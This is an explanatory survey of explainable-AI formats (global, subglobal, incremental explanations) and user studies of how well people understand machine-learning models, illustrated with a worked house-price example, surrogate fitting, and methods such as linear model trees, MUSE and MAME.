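# Global, subglobal, local and incremental explanations of machine-learning models, and how well people understand them

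## What an explanation format is and how understanding is tested

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a rule derived from data rather than written by a programmer. The pieces of information in the input are called features, and the output is called a prediction. For example, a model might predict a house's price from its floor area and number of bathrooms. Accurate models often combine their features in so many ways that even their developers cannot follow the calculation. Explainable AI is the study of how to describe such models to people, including lay users, who have no training in machine learning.

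A description short enough to read has to leave out most of the model. One way to lose less is to describe the model for fewer inputs at a time. The set of inputs for which an explanation should hold is its scope, and explanations come in four formats that treat scope differently:

- A global explanation is one summary for all inputs.
- A subglobal explanation sorts the inputs into groups and gives each group its own summary.
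- A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, and at most for inputs very similar to that one.
- An incremental explanation gives a base summary for typical cases and then lists the corrections that special cases need.

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, proposed the incremental format and tested it against the other three.

### A model that prices four houses

A small invented example makes the formats easier to compare. A model prices a house in thousands of dollars ($k) from its area *a*, in thousands of square feet, and its number of bathrooms *b*:

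- if *a* is below 2.5, the price is 100 + 100*a* + 20*b*
- if *a* is 2.5 or more, the price is −150 + 200*a* + 20*b*

| Area *a* | Bathrooms *b* | Calculation | Price ($k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 + 100 + 20 | 220 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 + 200 + 40 | 340 |
| 3 | 2 | −150 + 600 + 40 | 490 |
| 4 | 3 | −150 + 800 + 60 | 710 |

Each formula is linear, meaning it multiplies every feature by a fixed number and adds the results to a constant (100 or −150). The fixed number is the feature's factor, here $20k per bathroom. The product is the feature's contribution to a particular price, so two bathrooms contribute $40k. The −150 makes the two formulas agree at 2,500 square feet, where both give 350 plus the bathrooms' contribution. It is easy to misread as a sign that large houses lose value, but each square foot above 2,500 adds twice as much to the price as one below.

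A rule such as "area below 2.5" defines a subspace, which is part of the space of all possible inputs. When Bo and colleagues divided real house sales in King County, USA, into two subspaces, the best dividing line was 2,500 square feet, which corresponds to the boundary in the example. Most of the houses were smaller than that, so small houses were the typical cases and large houses were the special ones.

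### Surrogate models and faithfulness

Anyone who had the two formulas would need no further explanation, but real models are rarely that simple. The King County model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and printing it out would not help anyone understand it. Researchers therefore often fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. They run the complex model on many inputs, record its predictions, and pick the simple model whose outputs come closest to those predictions. They do not use the actual sale prices in this step.

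Faithfulness is how closely the explanation's output matches the model's prediction. Suppose someone uses the small-house formula, 100 + 100*a* + 20*b*, to explain the whole example model. It matches the model exactly for the first two houses. For the third it gives 440 where the model gives 490, and for the fourth it gives 560 where the model gives 710. The average error over the four houses is $50k, and all of the error comes from one subspace.

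A faithful explanation can still describe a bad model. If the fourth house sells for $600k, the model's prediction of $710k was wrong by $110k, but a surrogate that also outputs $710k is perfectly faithful to the model.

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a definition that ties these ideas together. Let *f* be the complex model, *T* a candidate simple model and *A* a region of the input space. Let *L*(*T*, *f*, *A*) measure how badly *T* approximates *f* on *A*, and let Ω(*T*) measure how complicated *T* is, for instance by counting its rules or its non-zero factors. Then *T* is an explanation of *f* on *A* if it meets two conditions:

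- *L*(*T*, *f*, *A*) ≤ inf *L*(*T*′, *f*, *A*) + ε, where the infimum (the lowest achievable value) runs over all candidates *T*′
- Ω(*T*) ≤ κ

In words, no candidate is more faithful than *T* by more than a small tolerance ε, and *T* stays under a complexity limit κ. Global and local explanations differ only in *A*, which is the whole region in which people intend to use the model for a global explanation, and only the inputs within some distance *r* of the case in question for a local one. The first condition only compares *T* with the other candidates. If every candidate is a straight line and the model curves sharply, the best line meets this condition however large its errors are, so it matters that a study reports faithfulness as a number.

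### Scope and form

An explanation's scope is separate from its form, which is how it presents its content. A global explanation of the example model could be a table of factors, a rule ("if the area is 2.5 or more, the price is at least $350k"), a chart of price against area, or a few houses with their prices. A local explanation could also take any of these forms.

Many studies change scope and form together, which makes their results hard to interpret. If people do better with a global decision tree than with a local bar chart, the reason could be the wider scope or the tree format. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five methods that also differ in both scope and form. LIME fits linear factors in the neighbourhood of a single input. Anchor gives a rule, and the model very likely makes the same prediction wherever the rule's conditions hold. A third method shows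 a similar known case. If people do better with one of these methods, that is weak evidence about scope.

Bo and colleagues avoided the problem by writing all four formats as linear factors. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) did the reverse, keeping every explanation global and varying the form. Its 340 participants saw linear factors, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. They had to predict which of two classes a model would assign to a wine or a mushroom, so guessing would have scored 50%. Both kinds of explanation agreed with the model on 90% of the cases. For mushrooms, participants did better with the tree than with factors while the explanation was visible (78.7% correct against 65.6%). For wine, they did better with factors than with the tree once the explanation was hidden (72.3% against 63.9%). So form alone can change a score by about ten points in either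 direction, which is easily enough to hide a difference in scope or be mistaken for one.

### Tests of understanding

The standard test is forward simulation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines this as a task in which a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is true. For the house with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the right answer is 490, even if the house sold for 450. The score is usually the size of the error when the output is a number, and the share of correct answers when it is a category.

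Test results depend heavily on whether participants can see the explanation. Supported understanding is accuracy with the explanation on view, and sustained understanding is accuracy on new cases with their explanation hidden. Supported understanding is easier to inflate, because many explanations display their own estimate of the output, which participants can copy. Hase and Bansal note that LIME displays a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the answer. They therefore tested people on different inputs from the ones they had explained. They also measured how well people did after seeing the same examples without explanations, and they balanced the cases on which the model was right and wrong so that people could not score well just by guessing the correct label.

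Sustained understanding depends on memory as well as comprehension. In the 2026 experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people who learned from the decision tree scored about 15 points lower on mushrooms and 11 points lower on wine when they had to work without it. People who learned from factors showed no significant loss. A study that reported only one of the two scores, with or without the explanation, would have ranked the explanations differently.

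Counterfactual simulation reverses the task by asking a person what change to the input would produce a desired output. For example, the person might be asked how much more area would raise the price of the house with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2 from $340k to $400k. Someone who knows only the small-house factor of $100k per thousand square feet will answer 600 square feet. But the larger factor applies above 2,500 square feet, so 550 is enough. The test can therefore reveal that a person doesn't know about this boundary, which forward simulation on small houses would not.

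This task is also hard. On wine, participants in the 2026 study changed the model's output in 43.6% of attempts with factors and 26.8% with rules. Hase and Bansal used an easier version, in which the experimenter edits the input and the participant predicts the new output. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, although both versions have the same name.

Researchers can also ask people to recall the factors themselves, for example $100k per thousand square feet and $20k per bathroom for the small houses. This measures memory for the explanation, but someone may remember every factor and still predict badly because they get the arithmetic wrong. People can also predict well without being able to name the pattern they were meant to learn, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would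 classify curves, with a coloured band meant to mark the stretch of each curve that decided its class. Of the 51 people whose bands were always in the right place, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 test cases correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could then name the pattern behind the classes, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of them may have known more than they could put into words, since the curves were abstract, but prediction scores alone don't fully measure understanding.

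It also does not show that a person has understood the explanation itself. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) separates understanding a model from knowing which conclusions an explanation of it can support. A person who reads "$100k per thousand square feet" in a local explanation of the second house and applies it to the fourth has made an out-of-scope reading, which is a conclusion that the explanation does not support.

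### Why self-ratings cannot replace tests

It is much easier to ask people whether they understand, and researchers still do so. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants reported better understanding and more trust when the charts explaining an AI's decisions came with text from a language model. These ratings don't measure whether participants could predict the AI's decisions better.

People who rate their own understanding may not notice their mistakes, because they do not know the correct answers. A reader who has learned the small-house formula and assumes it applies to every house will feel as sure about the fourth house as about the first, but their estimate for the fourth will be off by $150k. Local explanations may be especially likely to produce this misplaced confidence.

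Hase and Bansal asked students with some training in computer science or statistics to rate each explanation from 1 to 7. For text, the researchers estimated that a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This range is compatible with either no relationship or a modest one.

Baer and colleagues give another reason to expect ratings of understanding to fail where designers need them. For some groups, they shifted the coloured bands so that the bands overlapped the decisive stretch by only 85, 70 or 55%. At 55% overlap, participants were right 52.5% of the time, which is about chance, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown correctly placed bands. In the group with correct bands, ratings tracked accuracy to some extent, but mainly among people who predicted well. Among those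 who did not, the correlation was close to zero.

### Understanding a model and deciding with its help

A buyer may be able to predict that the example model will price the fourth house at $710k, but to decide whether to pay that much, she also needs to know when the model is wrong. For example, the model has no feature for a leaking roof, so it could overprice a house that has one.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw the model's factors, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the factors of a two-feature model were best at predicting its output. They followed its advice no more closely than the others did, although doing so would have improved their estimates. When the model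 priced unusual apartments far too high, people who could see its factors were *less* likely to correct the error. Information overload was probably the cause, since the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the apartments' odd features.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two tasks that used the same simulated AI, which judged the fat content of meals. People who had to predict the AI's answer preferred explanations that showed similar meals. People who had to judge the fat content themselves, with the AI's help, preferred lists of ingredients, even though they caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, but people making their own decision can ignore it.

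More recent work suggests that the effect of explanations on decisions depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was then 48.8%. On verbal logic questions, with 80 other participants, explanations from a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the answer alone, perhaps because a reader can check a verbal argument against the question. These explanations argued for single answers and did not summarise a model, so the results are more relevant to decisions than to explanation formats.

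*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that there is little evidence that explanations improve decisions, citing a meta-analysis and individual studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, criticizes researchers for seldom explaining how their test tasks relate to real uses.

Bo and colleagues left a decision task out of their 2024 experiment because people bring their own knowledge of houses to a purchase and differ in how much a low price matters to them, and because the extra work would have tired participants. These are fair reasons, but as a result the only direct comparison of all four formats measures how well people predict and remember a model. It doesn't test how well they would use it to choose a house.

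## Global explanations: one summary for every input

A global explanation of the house-price model has to describe small and large houses at once. If it uses factors, it applies the same number for area, the same number for bathrooms and the same constant to every house.

### Fitting one set of factors

Bo and colleagues write the global surrogate as a sum. For a house with area *a* and *b* bathrooms, it is

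*ỹ* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*

Here *ỹ* is the surrogate's estimate, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the factors, and *w*₀ is the constant. The three numbers come from least squares. For each of *N* houses, the computer takes the gap between the model's prediction *ŷ* and the surrogate's estimate and squares it. It then picks the values that make the average square as small as possible:

minimise (1/*N*) Σ (*ŷ*ᵢ − *w*₀ − *w*₁*a*ᵢ − *w*₂*b*ᵢ)²

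Because the errors are squared, one error of $100k counts as much as four errors of $50k. For the four example houses, the result is 25 + 150*a* + 20*b*.

| Area *a* | Bathrooms *b* | Model's prediction ($k) | Surrogate's estimate ($k) | Prediction minus estimate ($k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 220 | 195 | +25 |
| 2 | 2 | 340 | 365 | −25 |
| 3 | 2 | 490 | 515 | −25 |
| 4 | 3 | 710 | 685 | +25 |

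The surrogate misses every price by $25k, while using the small-house formula for all four houses missed by $50k on average. The surrogate's bathroom factor is right, but its area factor of $150k per thousand square feet is wrong for every house, because the model adds $100k per thousand below 2,500 square feet and $200k above. Adding 500 square feet to the first house would raise the surrogate's price by $75k but the model's by only $50k. For the third house, the model's price would rise by $100k.

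This problem barely lowers R², a common measure of faithfulness. R² is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces, and here it is 98%. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, warns that a global surrogate can smooth away distinct regimes, and recommends flagging the regions where the surrogate is unreliable. In the table, the signs of the errors reveal the bend, since the estimates are too low at both ends and too high in the middle, but someone who sees only the factors has no evidence of it.

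The factors also depend on which houses go into the fit. Most houses in the King County data were small, so suppose the example data contain three copies of each small house and one of each large house. Least squares then gives 62.5 + 175*a* − 30*b*. The bathroom factor is negative, although an extra bathroom adds $20k to every price the model produces. This can happen because bigger houses also have more bathrooms, so the fit can offset one factor with the other to approximate the bend. A lay user would reasonably but wrongly conclude that extra bathrooms lower the model's prices.

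The fit ignores sale prices, so its factors describe the model rather than the market. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and found that a surrogate could have a high R² and still lose the network's predictive advantage over simpler models. In several cases, a linear model fitted directly to the data predicted outcomes better than the surrogate. "$150k per thousand square feet" is therefore a poor guide to what extra space is worth to a buyer.

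### Lists of feature importance

Many global explanations contain no factors and only rank the features. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software package for SHAP, a popular explanation method, produces such a ranking. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction into contributions, one for each feature. To rank the features globally, the package ignores the minus signs, averages each feature's contributions over all the training data, and sorts the features by the result.

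The average price of the four example houses is $440k. The fourth house is $270k above the average, and SHAP assigns $250k of that difference to its area and $20k to its bathrooms. The first house is $220k below the average, and SHAP assigns −$200k to its area and −$20k to its bathrooms. The absolute contributions over the four houses average $150k for area and $10k for bathrooms, so the global list is "area 150, bathrooms 10".

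The 150 is the typical amount by which area moves a price away from the average, and it equals the surrogate's area factor only by coincidence. Readers can't calculate a price from the list, because it has no constant and no amount per square foot. It also doesn't show whether area raises or lowers the price, since a model that predicted lower prices for larger houses could produce the same list. The list does show that area matters much more than bathrooms across these houses, but readers may wrongly take this to describe each individual house.

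Averaging can also make a feature look more widely important than it is. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average contribution, but they were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower average contribution but were in the top three for 34%. Capital gains have a large effect on the predictions for a few people, and the average does not distinguish this from a moderate effect on the predictions for everyone.

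In 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed seven machine-learning developers who already used explanation tools in their work, to see what they would do with feature lists that disagreed. The developers first saw the usual list and described what they thought the model had learned. They then saw three more lists of the same features: one ranked by the full range of each feature's contributions, one by that range without the top and bottom 5%, and one by how often each feature was in the top three.

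The developers became less sure of their first answers, and one no longer knew which list to trust. Five used the disagreements to look for odd behaviour or bugs. A developer following up one of the new lists found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped data. Three developers looked for features that ranked highly on more than one list and became more confident about those.

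The developers' doubts were probably healthy, because their first answers had relied on a handful of top-ranked features. Having charts of the full spread of contributions from the start had not made them cautious. But the study did not test whether their later answers were more accurate, and everyone saw the single list first. The developers also worried about how long it would take to compare lists. Lay users usually cannot inspect the data to find out why two lists disagree, so extra lists might make them doubtful without leading them to any discoveries.

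In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations of credit decisions against the requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They found a global SHAP chart misleading and thought an average consumer would struggle to understand it. One objected that the chart did not help in arguing that a particular person was creditworthy. The study did not test consumers themselves.

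### Predicting a model from its factors

People can calculate a model's output from a set of factors, but not from a ranking. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show how well people do this in favourable conditions. The model was linear, so its factors described it exactly, and any errors in forward simulation came from the participants or the presentation.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people in the US were randomly assigned to five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its factors either visible or hidden, and the fifth saw no model. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The four groups with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants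 had to guess what the model would predict for new ones.

People who saw two factors made the smallest errors, and people who saw eight made the largest, even compared with those who saw no factors and had only the practice apartments to go on. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, had the same best and worst groups. The researchers noticed the poor results with eight factors only after the fact, but the results appeared in both experiments. Even an exact global explanation can apparently be worse than none if it requires too much arithmetic.

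Confusing factors may have contributed. The eight-feature model had a negative factor for the total number of rooms, which the researchers thought participants might have taken for a mistake. The factor was negative because the total overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The −30 for bathrooms in the example above arises in the same way.

These tests measured supported understanding, because the factors stayed visible. A pilot for the third experiment gives a hint about sustained understanding. People in the pilot estimated each apartment's price before they saw the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two factors with earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's than the other groups did. The researchers suspect these participants had remembered the amounts per bathroom and per square foot.

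### Why visible factors can hide an error

The model's large bathroom factor made it overprice small apartments with many bathrooms. It valued a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment at $1.19 million, though the real price was $649,000. The researchers also invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued at about $1.5 million. In each of the first two experiments, people who could see the factors stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, the two groups' corrections did not differ significantly, perhaps because its layout was less strange.

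This result is surprising, because the factors show exactly where the error comes from. Three bathrooms alone add $1.05 million. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible reasons. People who forecast the model's output well had just written down a very high number, which was still on the screen when they made their own estimate, so they may have anchored on it. Alternatively, seeing the factors may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout.

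In the third experiment, 1,000 people gave their own price before they saw the model. Visible factors then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the errors, which is consistent with both anchoring and distraction. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the forecasting step, and visible factors again made people worse at correcting errors. Anchoring on a forecast therefore can't be the whole explanation. Distraction seems more likely because a note about the strange layout nearly eliminated the harm, but none of the experiments measured attention directly.

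Later studies suggest that the harm is real but depends on the model and how it is displayed. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (2024) accounted for people's prior beliefs and found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them more than the evidence justifies. The effect varied in size between models that seem equally easy to interpret. In *What do we even know about interpretability?* (2024), Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people one model either as rules or as a scoring formula. People relied more on the formula and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the formula's whole numbers with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the rules, so looking simple may be enough to increase reliance.

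*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found no such harm when people forecast demand for bicycles. People who could see charts of how a model used each feature made slightly smaller errors than those given a black-box model, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). The study averaged errors over the task, which could hide worse performance on a few unusual cases.

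### Factors or rules

A global explanation can also be a decision tree, which applies a series of tests such as "is the area 2.5 or more?", so it can treat small and large houses differently. This may be why, in the 2026 experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people who could see their explanation did better with the tree on mushrooms, where the relationships are less linear than for wine. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree.

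Before the experiment, the researchers asked 24 students to think aloud while using both forms, and the students' comments show why a tree is harder to recall than to read. To use a tree from memory, a person has to remember the order of the features along each branch and the threshold for each one, and a mistake at any step can lead to the wrong answer. One student, for example, used a threshold of 0.56 instead of 0.72. Factors require less exact recall. Some students remembered only whether each feature counted for or against a class, then checked whether its value was high or low.

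To explain such differences, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person who uses these explanations. It stores each factor, and each part of a tree, as a separate memory that grows stronger with use and fades with time. If a memory is too weak, CoXAM can't retrieve it. For every case, it chooses the strategy with the highest value *V*:

*V* = (chance of a correct answer) − γ × (expected time)

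The number γ represents how much the person minds spending time. The researchers fitted γ and two other settings, for memory and for noise in reasoning, to each participant. The correlation between CoXAM's accuracy and the participants' accuracy was then 0.91 across 12 experimental conditions.

CoXAM also uses a simulation to estimate how well each strategy works. On wine, the simulation was right 73.3% of the time when it used a rough sense of each feature's direction and weight, and 48.1% when it did approximate arithmetic with the factors. On mushrooms, the arithmetic did better (62.7% against 52.8%), probably because the numbers were smaller. If these estimates are right, people can learn a lot from factors without multiplying by them. But the simulation was fitted to the participants' own answers, so its results make the strategies plausible without proving that people used them.

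Another group saw a hybrid explanation, which showed either the factors or the tree, chosen at random for each case. Like the group with factors, they were not significantly less accurate when the explanation was hidden. CoXAM predicted that they would mostly use the tree. On the wine data, using the tree was slightly less accurate than relying on a rough sense of the factors, but it took about 9 seconds instead of 11.

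Complexity mattered less than in the apartment experiments. Six factors were not significantly worse than three, and deeper trees were not significantly worse than shallow ones. One possible reason is that choosing between two classes only requires knowing whether the total is above or below zero, while predicting a price requires the total itself.

These results probably overstate how well the general public would do. The researchers excluded 300 people who failed questions about the interface and the explanations, leaving 340. Participants also learned the AI's answer after each forward-simulation case, and every group received some explanation. Some of their accuracy when they could not see an explanation may therefore have come from practice.

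### What a lay user can get from a global explanation

A lay user can learn from 25 + 150*a* + 20*b* that both features raise the price, and can use it to estimate each of the four example prices to within $25k. There are so few factors that she may also remember them well enough to make rough predictions later. This assumes she is comfortable with factors, which some less technical participants struggled to grasp in interviews for *Comparables XAI* (2026), a study that also dealt with house prices.

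She can't learn from the explanation how much an extra room's worth of space would add to the model's price for her house, or that the model treats large houses differently. She also can't tell where the explanation is least accurate about the model. At 2,500 square feet, its error is $50k, twice as large as for any house in the table. Printing the typical error of $25k beside the factors would show her that they are approximate, but she still wouldn't know that the model has two rates for area.

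## Subglobal explanations: a separate summary for each group of inputs

A global explanation of the house-price model can give only one amount per square foot, although the model uses two. A subglobal explanation can give each group of houses its own amount. This works well only if a simple formula fits each group closely and readers can tell which group a house belongs to. Several methods fit the groups closely but produce groups that readers can't recognise.

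### Growing a linear model tree

Bo and colleagues built their subglobal explanations with a linear model tree, which is a decision tree that ends in linear formulas instead of single answers. The computer grows one in four steps:

1. Pick a feature and a threshold, such as area and 1.5, and divide the houses at that point.
2. Fit a separate set of factors to each side by least squares, as for a global explanation.
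3. Add up the squared errors from both sides.
4. Repeat this for every feature and threshold, and keep the split with the lowest total.

The explanation consists of the winning rule and the factors for each side. The computer can split each side again, but Bo and colleagues stopped after one split to keep the explanation short.

The four example houses are too few to show how this works, because two houses on each side of a split can't determine a formula's three numbers. Suppose there are eight houses. Four are small, with 1,000 or 2,000 square feet and one or two bathrooms, and four are large, with 3,000 or 4,000 square feet and two or three bathrooms. Each group includes every combination. The best global formula is still 25 + 150*a* + 20*b*, and it still misses every price by $25k. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for each possible split.

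| Split | Typical error ($k) |
|---|---|
| None (global explanation) | 25.0 |
| Bathrooms at 1.5 | 21.3 |
| Bathrooms at 2.5 | 21.3 |
| Area at 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Area at 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Area at 2.5 | 0.0 |

The tree therefore splits the houses at 2,500 square feet and recovers both of the model's formulas exactly: 100 + 100*a* + 20*b* for small houses and −150 + 200*a* + 20*b* for large ones. The reader now has to learn six numbers and a threshold instead of three numbers. The threshold in a subglobal explanation can also look more precise than the data justify. Here, 2,300 square feet would fit the eight houses just as well, because none of them has an area between 2,000 and 3,000 square feet.

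Real models rarely split so cleanly. On the King County houses, the average gap between explanation and model fell from $68.4k with global factors to $48.5k with subglobal ones. For a model of cars' fuel economy, splitting at 92 horsepower cut the gap from 1.91 to 1.08 miles per gallon. For a model of heart-disease risk, splitting at age 58 cut it only from 18.2 to 15.5 percentage points. One split presumably helps less when a model's behaviour changes gradually or depends on many features at once.

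### Boundaries that readers can use

The position of the threshold affects the factors on both sides. With a split at 3,500 square feet, the best formula for the six smaller of the eight houses is about 59 + 120*a* + 29*b*. With a split at 1,500, the best formula for the six larger houses is about −52 + 180*a* + 11*b*. In the model, a bathroom always adds $20k to the price, but its factor is 29 in one explanation and 11 in the other because, as in the global fit, the factor includes part of the nonlinear effect of area.

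Bo and colleagues checked this on their three datasets by moving each threshold from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its feature. The factors shifted with the threshold, and the combined error was lowest at the tree's original threshold. A designer might still prefer a rounder number because it is easier to remember, though the explanation would be somewhat less faithful. Each factor in a subglobal explanation describes one group. In King County, the factor was $16k per bathroom for houses below 2,500 square feet and $57k for the rest, and another threshold could have produced different amounts.

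Each rule in the tree uses only one feature. Other methods can draw slanted boundaries, which combine features and may separate the groups more accurately. Bo and colleagues give the example "16(# Bathrooms) + 120(Grade) < 697", where grade is a rating of construction quality. To find the group for a house with two bathrooms and a grade of 5, a reader has to calculate 32 + 600 = 632 and compare it with 697 before starting to work out the price. The total also has no everyday meaning. "Below 2,500 square feet" is easier to apply, and people already think of houses as small or large. But if the model's behaviour changes along a slanted line, a one-feature rule will put some houses in the wrong group.

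The method that Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018) propose in *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* can be accurate but hard for a reader to use. It divides the model's *predictions* into intervals, such as prices from $200k to $400k, then clusters the inputs within each interval and fits a linear formula to each cluster. They prove that, for a version without clustering, enough data will bring the error close to the lowest that this kind of division allows. But a reader who wants to predict the model's price has to know roughly what it is before she can choose the formula. The method is therefore a poor fit for forward simulation, though it may help an analyst who can look up every prediction.

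### Rules grouped under rules

The summary for each group can also consist of rules. MUSE, short for Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations, produces two-level decision sets. An outer rule names the subspace, and inner rules give the model's decision within it. An invented set for a model that classifies patients as depressed or healthy could look like this:

- Age 50 or over: smoker → depressed; non-smoker → healthy
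- Age under 50: sleeps badly → depressed; sleeps well → healthy

Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, describe an earlier version called BETA. It searches for the set of rules *R* with the highest weighted score,

λ₁*f*₁(*R*) + λ₂*f*₂(*R*) + … + λ₅*f*₅(*R*)

The five scores reward a set for having few conditions, using different features in its outer and inner rules, avoiding overlap between rules, covering many cases, and agreeing with the model. The designer chooses the weights λ and limits the number of rules, their length and the number of subspaces. Finding the best set is too slow in general, so the program uses a search that is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score. If a patient matches no rule, the explanation gives the label the model most often assigns to such patients.

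In a 2017 online test of these explanations, 33 people each saw one of three rule-based summaries of a neural network that diagnosed depression. They then answered five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy. People with two-level sets answered 94.5% of the questions correctly and took an average of 160 seconds per question. People with a flat, unordered set of rules answered 89.2% correctly and took 231 seconds per question. Those with a decision list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule does, answered 83.7% correctly and took 369 seconds.

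The differences in time are large, but the differences in accuracy rest on only a few answers. If the groups were equal in size, each gave 55 answers, and people using the two-level set got about three more right than people using the flat one. Participants also had to work out what followed from the rules on the screen, which tested how well they read the explanation more than whether they could predict the network. Since all three summaries covered every patient, the result supports grouping rules under headings, not narrowing the scope.

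Another 11 people answered the same questions using customised explanations. If a question concerned a patient who smoked and did not exercise, smoking and exercise appeared in the outer rules. Accuracy was 98.3%, and the average time fell to 78 seconds. This suggests that the best way to group inputs depends on what the reader wants to know, which a designer cannot always foresee.

MUSE did much worse in a later study. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, asked 20 researchers and postgraduate students in AI and related fields to rate explanations from 1 to 5. Each person judged 18 cases, drawn from two datasets of tables and two of short texts. They rated how easy each explanation was to understand, how easily they could infer the model's behaviour from it, its size and its relevance. MUSE averaged 2.24 on tables, 1.24 on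 text and 1.74 overall. LIME scored 2.83 overall, and Moradi and Samwald's own method, CIE, scored 3.41.

MUSE builds its rules from feature values that occur often. In text, these are common words, which seldom distinguish one class from another. Its explanations were also less faithful on text, matching the model's label in 72–75% of cases, compared with 83–86% for LIME. The low scores were therefore probably due in part to the content of the rules rather than their grouping. Moradi and Samwald also used their own implementation of MUSE, which they had adapted to text. For each case they showed only the rules that applied to it, so participants never saw a summary of the whole model divided into subspaces. Participants also didn't have to predict anything. The low scores are a good reason not to use MUSE on text, but they are weak evidence about subglobal explanations in general.

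### Merging local explanations into groups

A subglobal explanation can also start from individual cases. MAME, which Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, introduced, gives every case its own set of factors and then gradually merges the sets. In its simplest form, it chooses the factors θᵢ for each case *x*ᵢ to minimise

Σᵢ Σ_z ψ(*x*ᵢ, *z*) (*f*(*z*) − θᵢ·*z*)² + Σᵢ αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ + β Σᵢ<ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂

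The first term measures how badly the factors reproduce the model *f* on inputs *z* near the case, with more weight ψ on closer inputs. The second keeps explanations short by pushing factors towards zero. The third penalises differences between the factors of different cases, and *w*ᵢⱼ sets the strength of this penalty for each pair.

When β is zero, every case keeps its own local explanation. As β rises, similar explanations become identical and the program merges them, until a single global explanation remains. This produces a tree with local explanations at the bottom, groups in the middle and the global explanation at the top. In the example model, the small houses would start with an area factor of about 100 and the large ones with about 200, so a middle level could contain one group of small houses and one of large houses.

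The linear model tree defines its groups by rules, but MAME assigns a new case to the group of the most similar known case, so readers have to judge the similarity themselves. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 30 data scientists from three technology companies. Each participant saw a chart that summarised a loan model with four groups of applicants. For ten new applicants, described by 22 financial features, they chose the most similar group and estimated the repayment probability the model would predict. Ten people used groups from MAME, ten used groups formed by clustering finished LIME explanations, and ten used four LIME explanations picked to be representative and varied.

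People with MAME's groups chose correctly in about 7 of 10 trials. People with the other two methods did so in fewer than 3, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. People with MAME's groups also made better estimates, with a mean squared error of about 0.036, much lower than for the other two methods. Their estimates were typically off by about 19 percentage points, so they were useful but rough.

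MAME's groups were clearly easier to recognise. However, the chart stayed visible and showed the model's average prediction for each group, so people who found the right group could copy its number. All three conditions used four groups, so the study compares ways of forming groups and can't show whether groups help more than a single global summary would.

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also applied MAME to a model that predicted pump failures in 2,500 oil wells. An industry expert chose a level of the tree with four groups and recognised two of them as the same type of pump from different manufacturers. This made the expert trust the model more. It's encouraging that the groups matched a real distinction, but most readers of an explanation don't know enough to notice such a match.

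*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) lets the user do more of the grouping. It is an interactive display that clusters local explanations by their contributions. One panel shows each explanation as a point on a map, and another compares the average contributions in each cluster. The user can select points and turn them into a new group.

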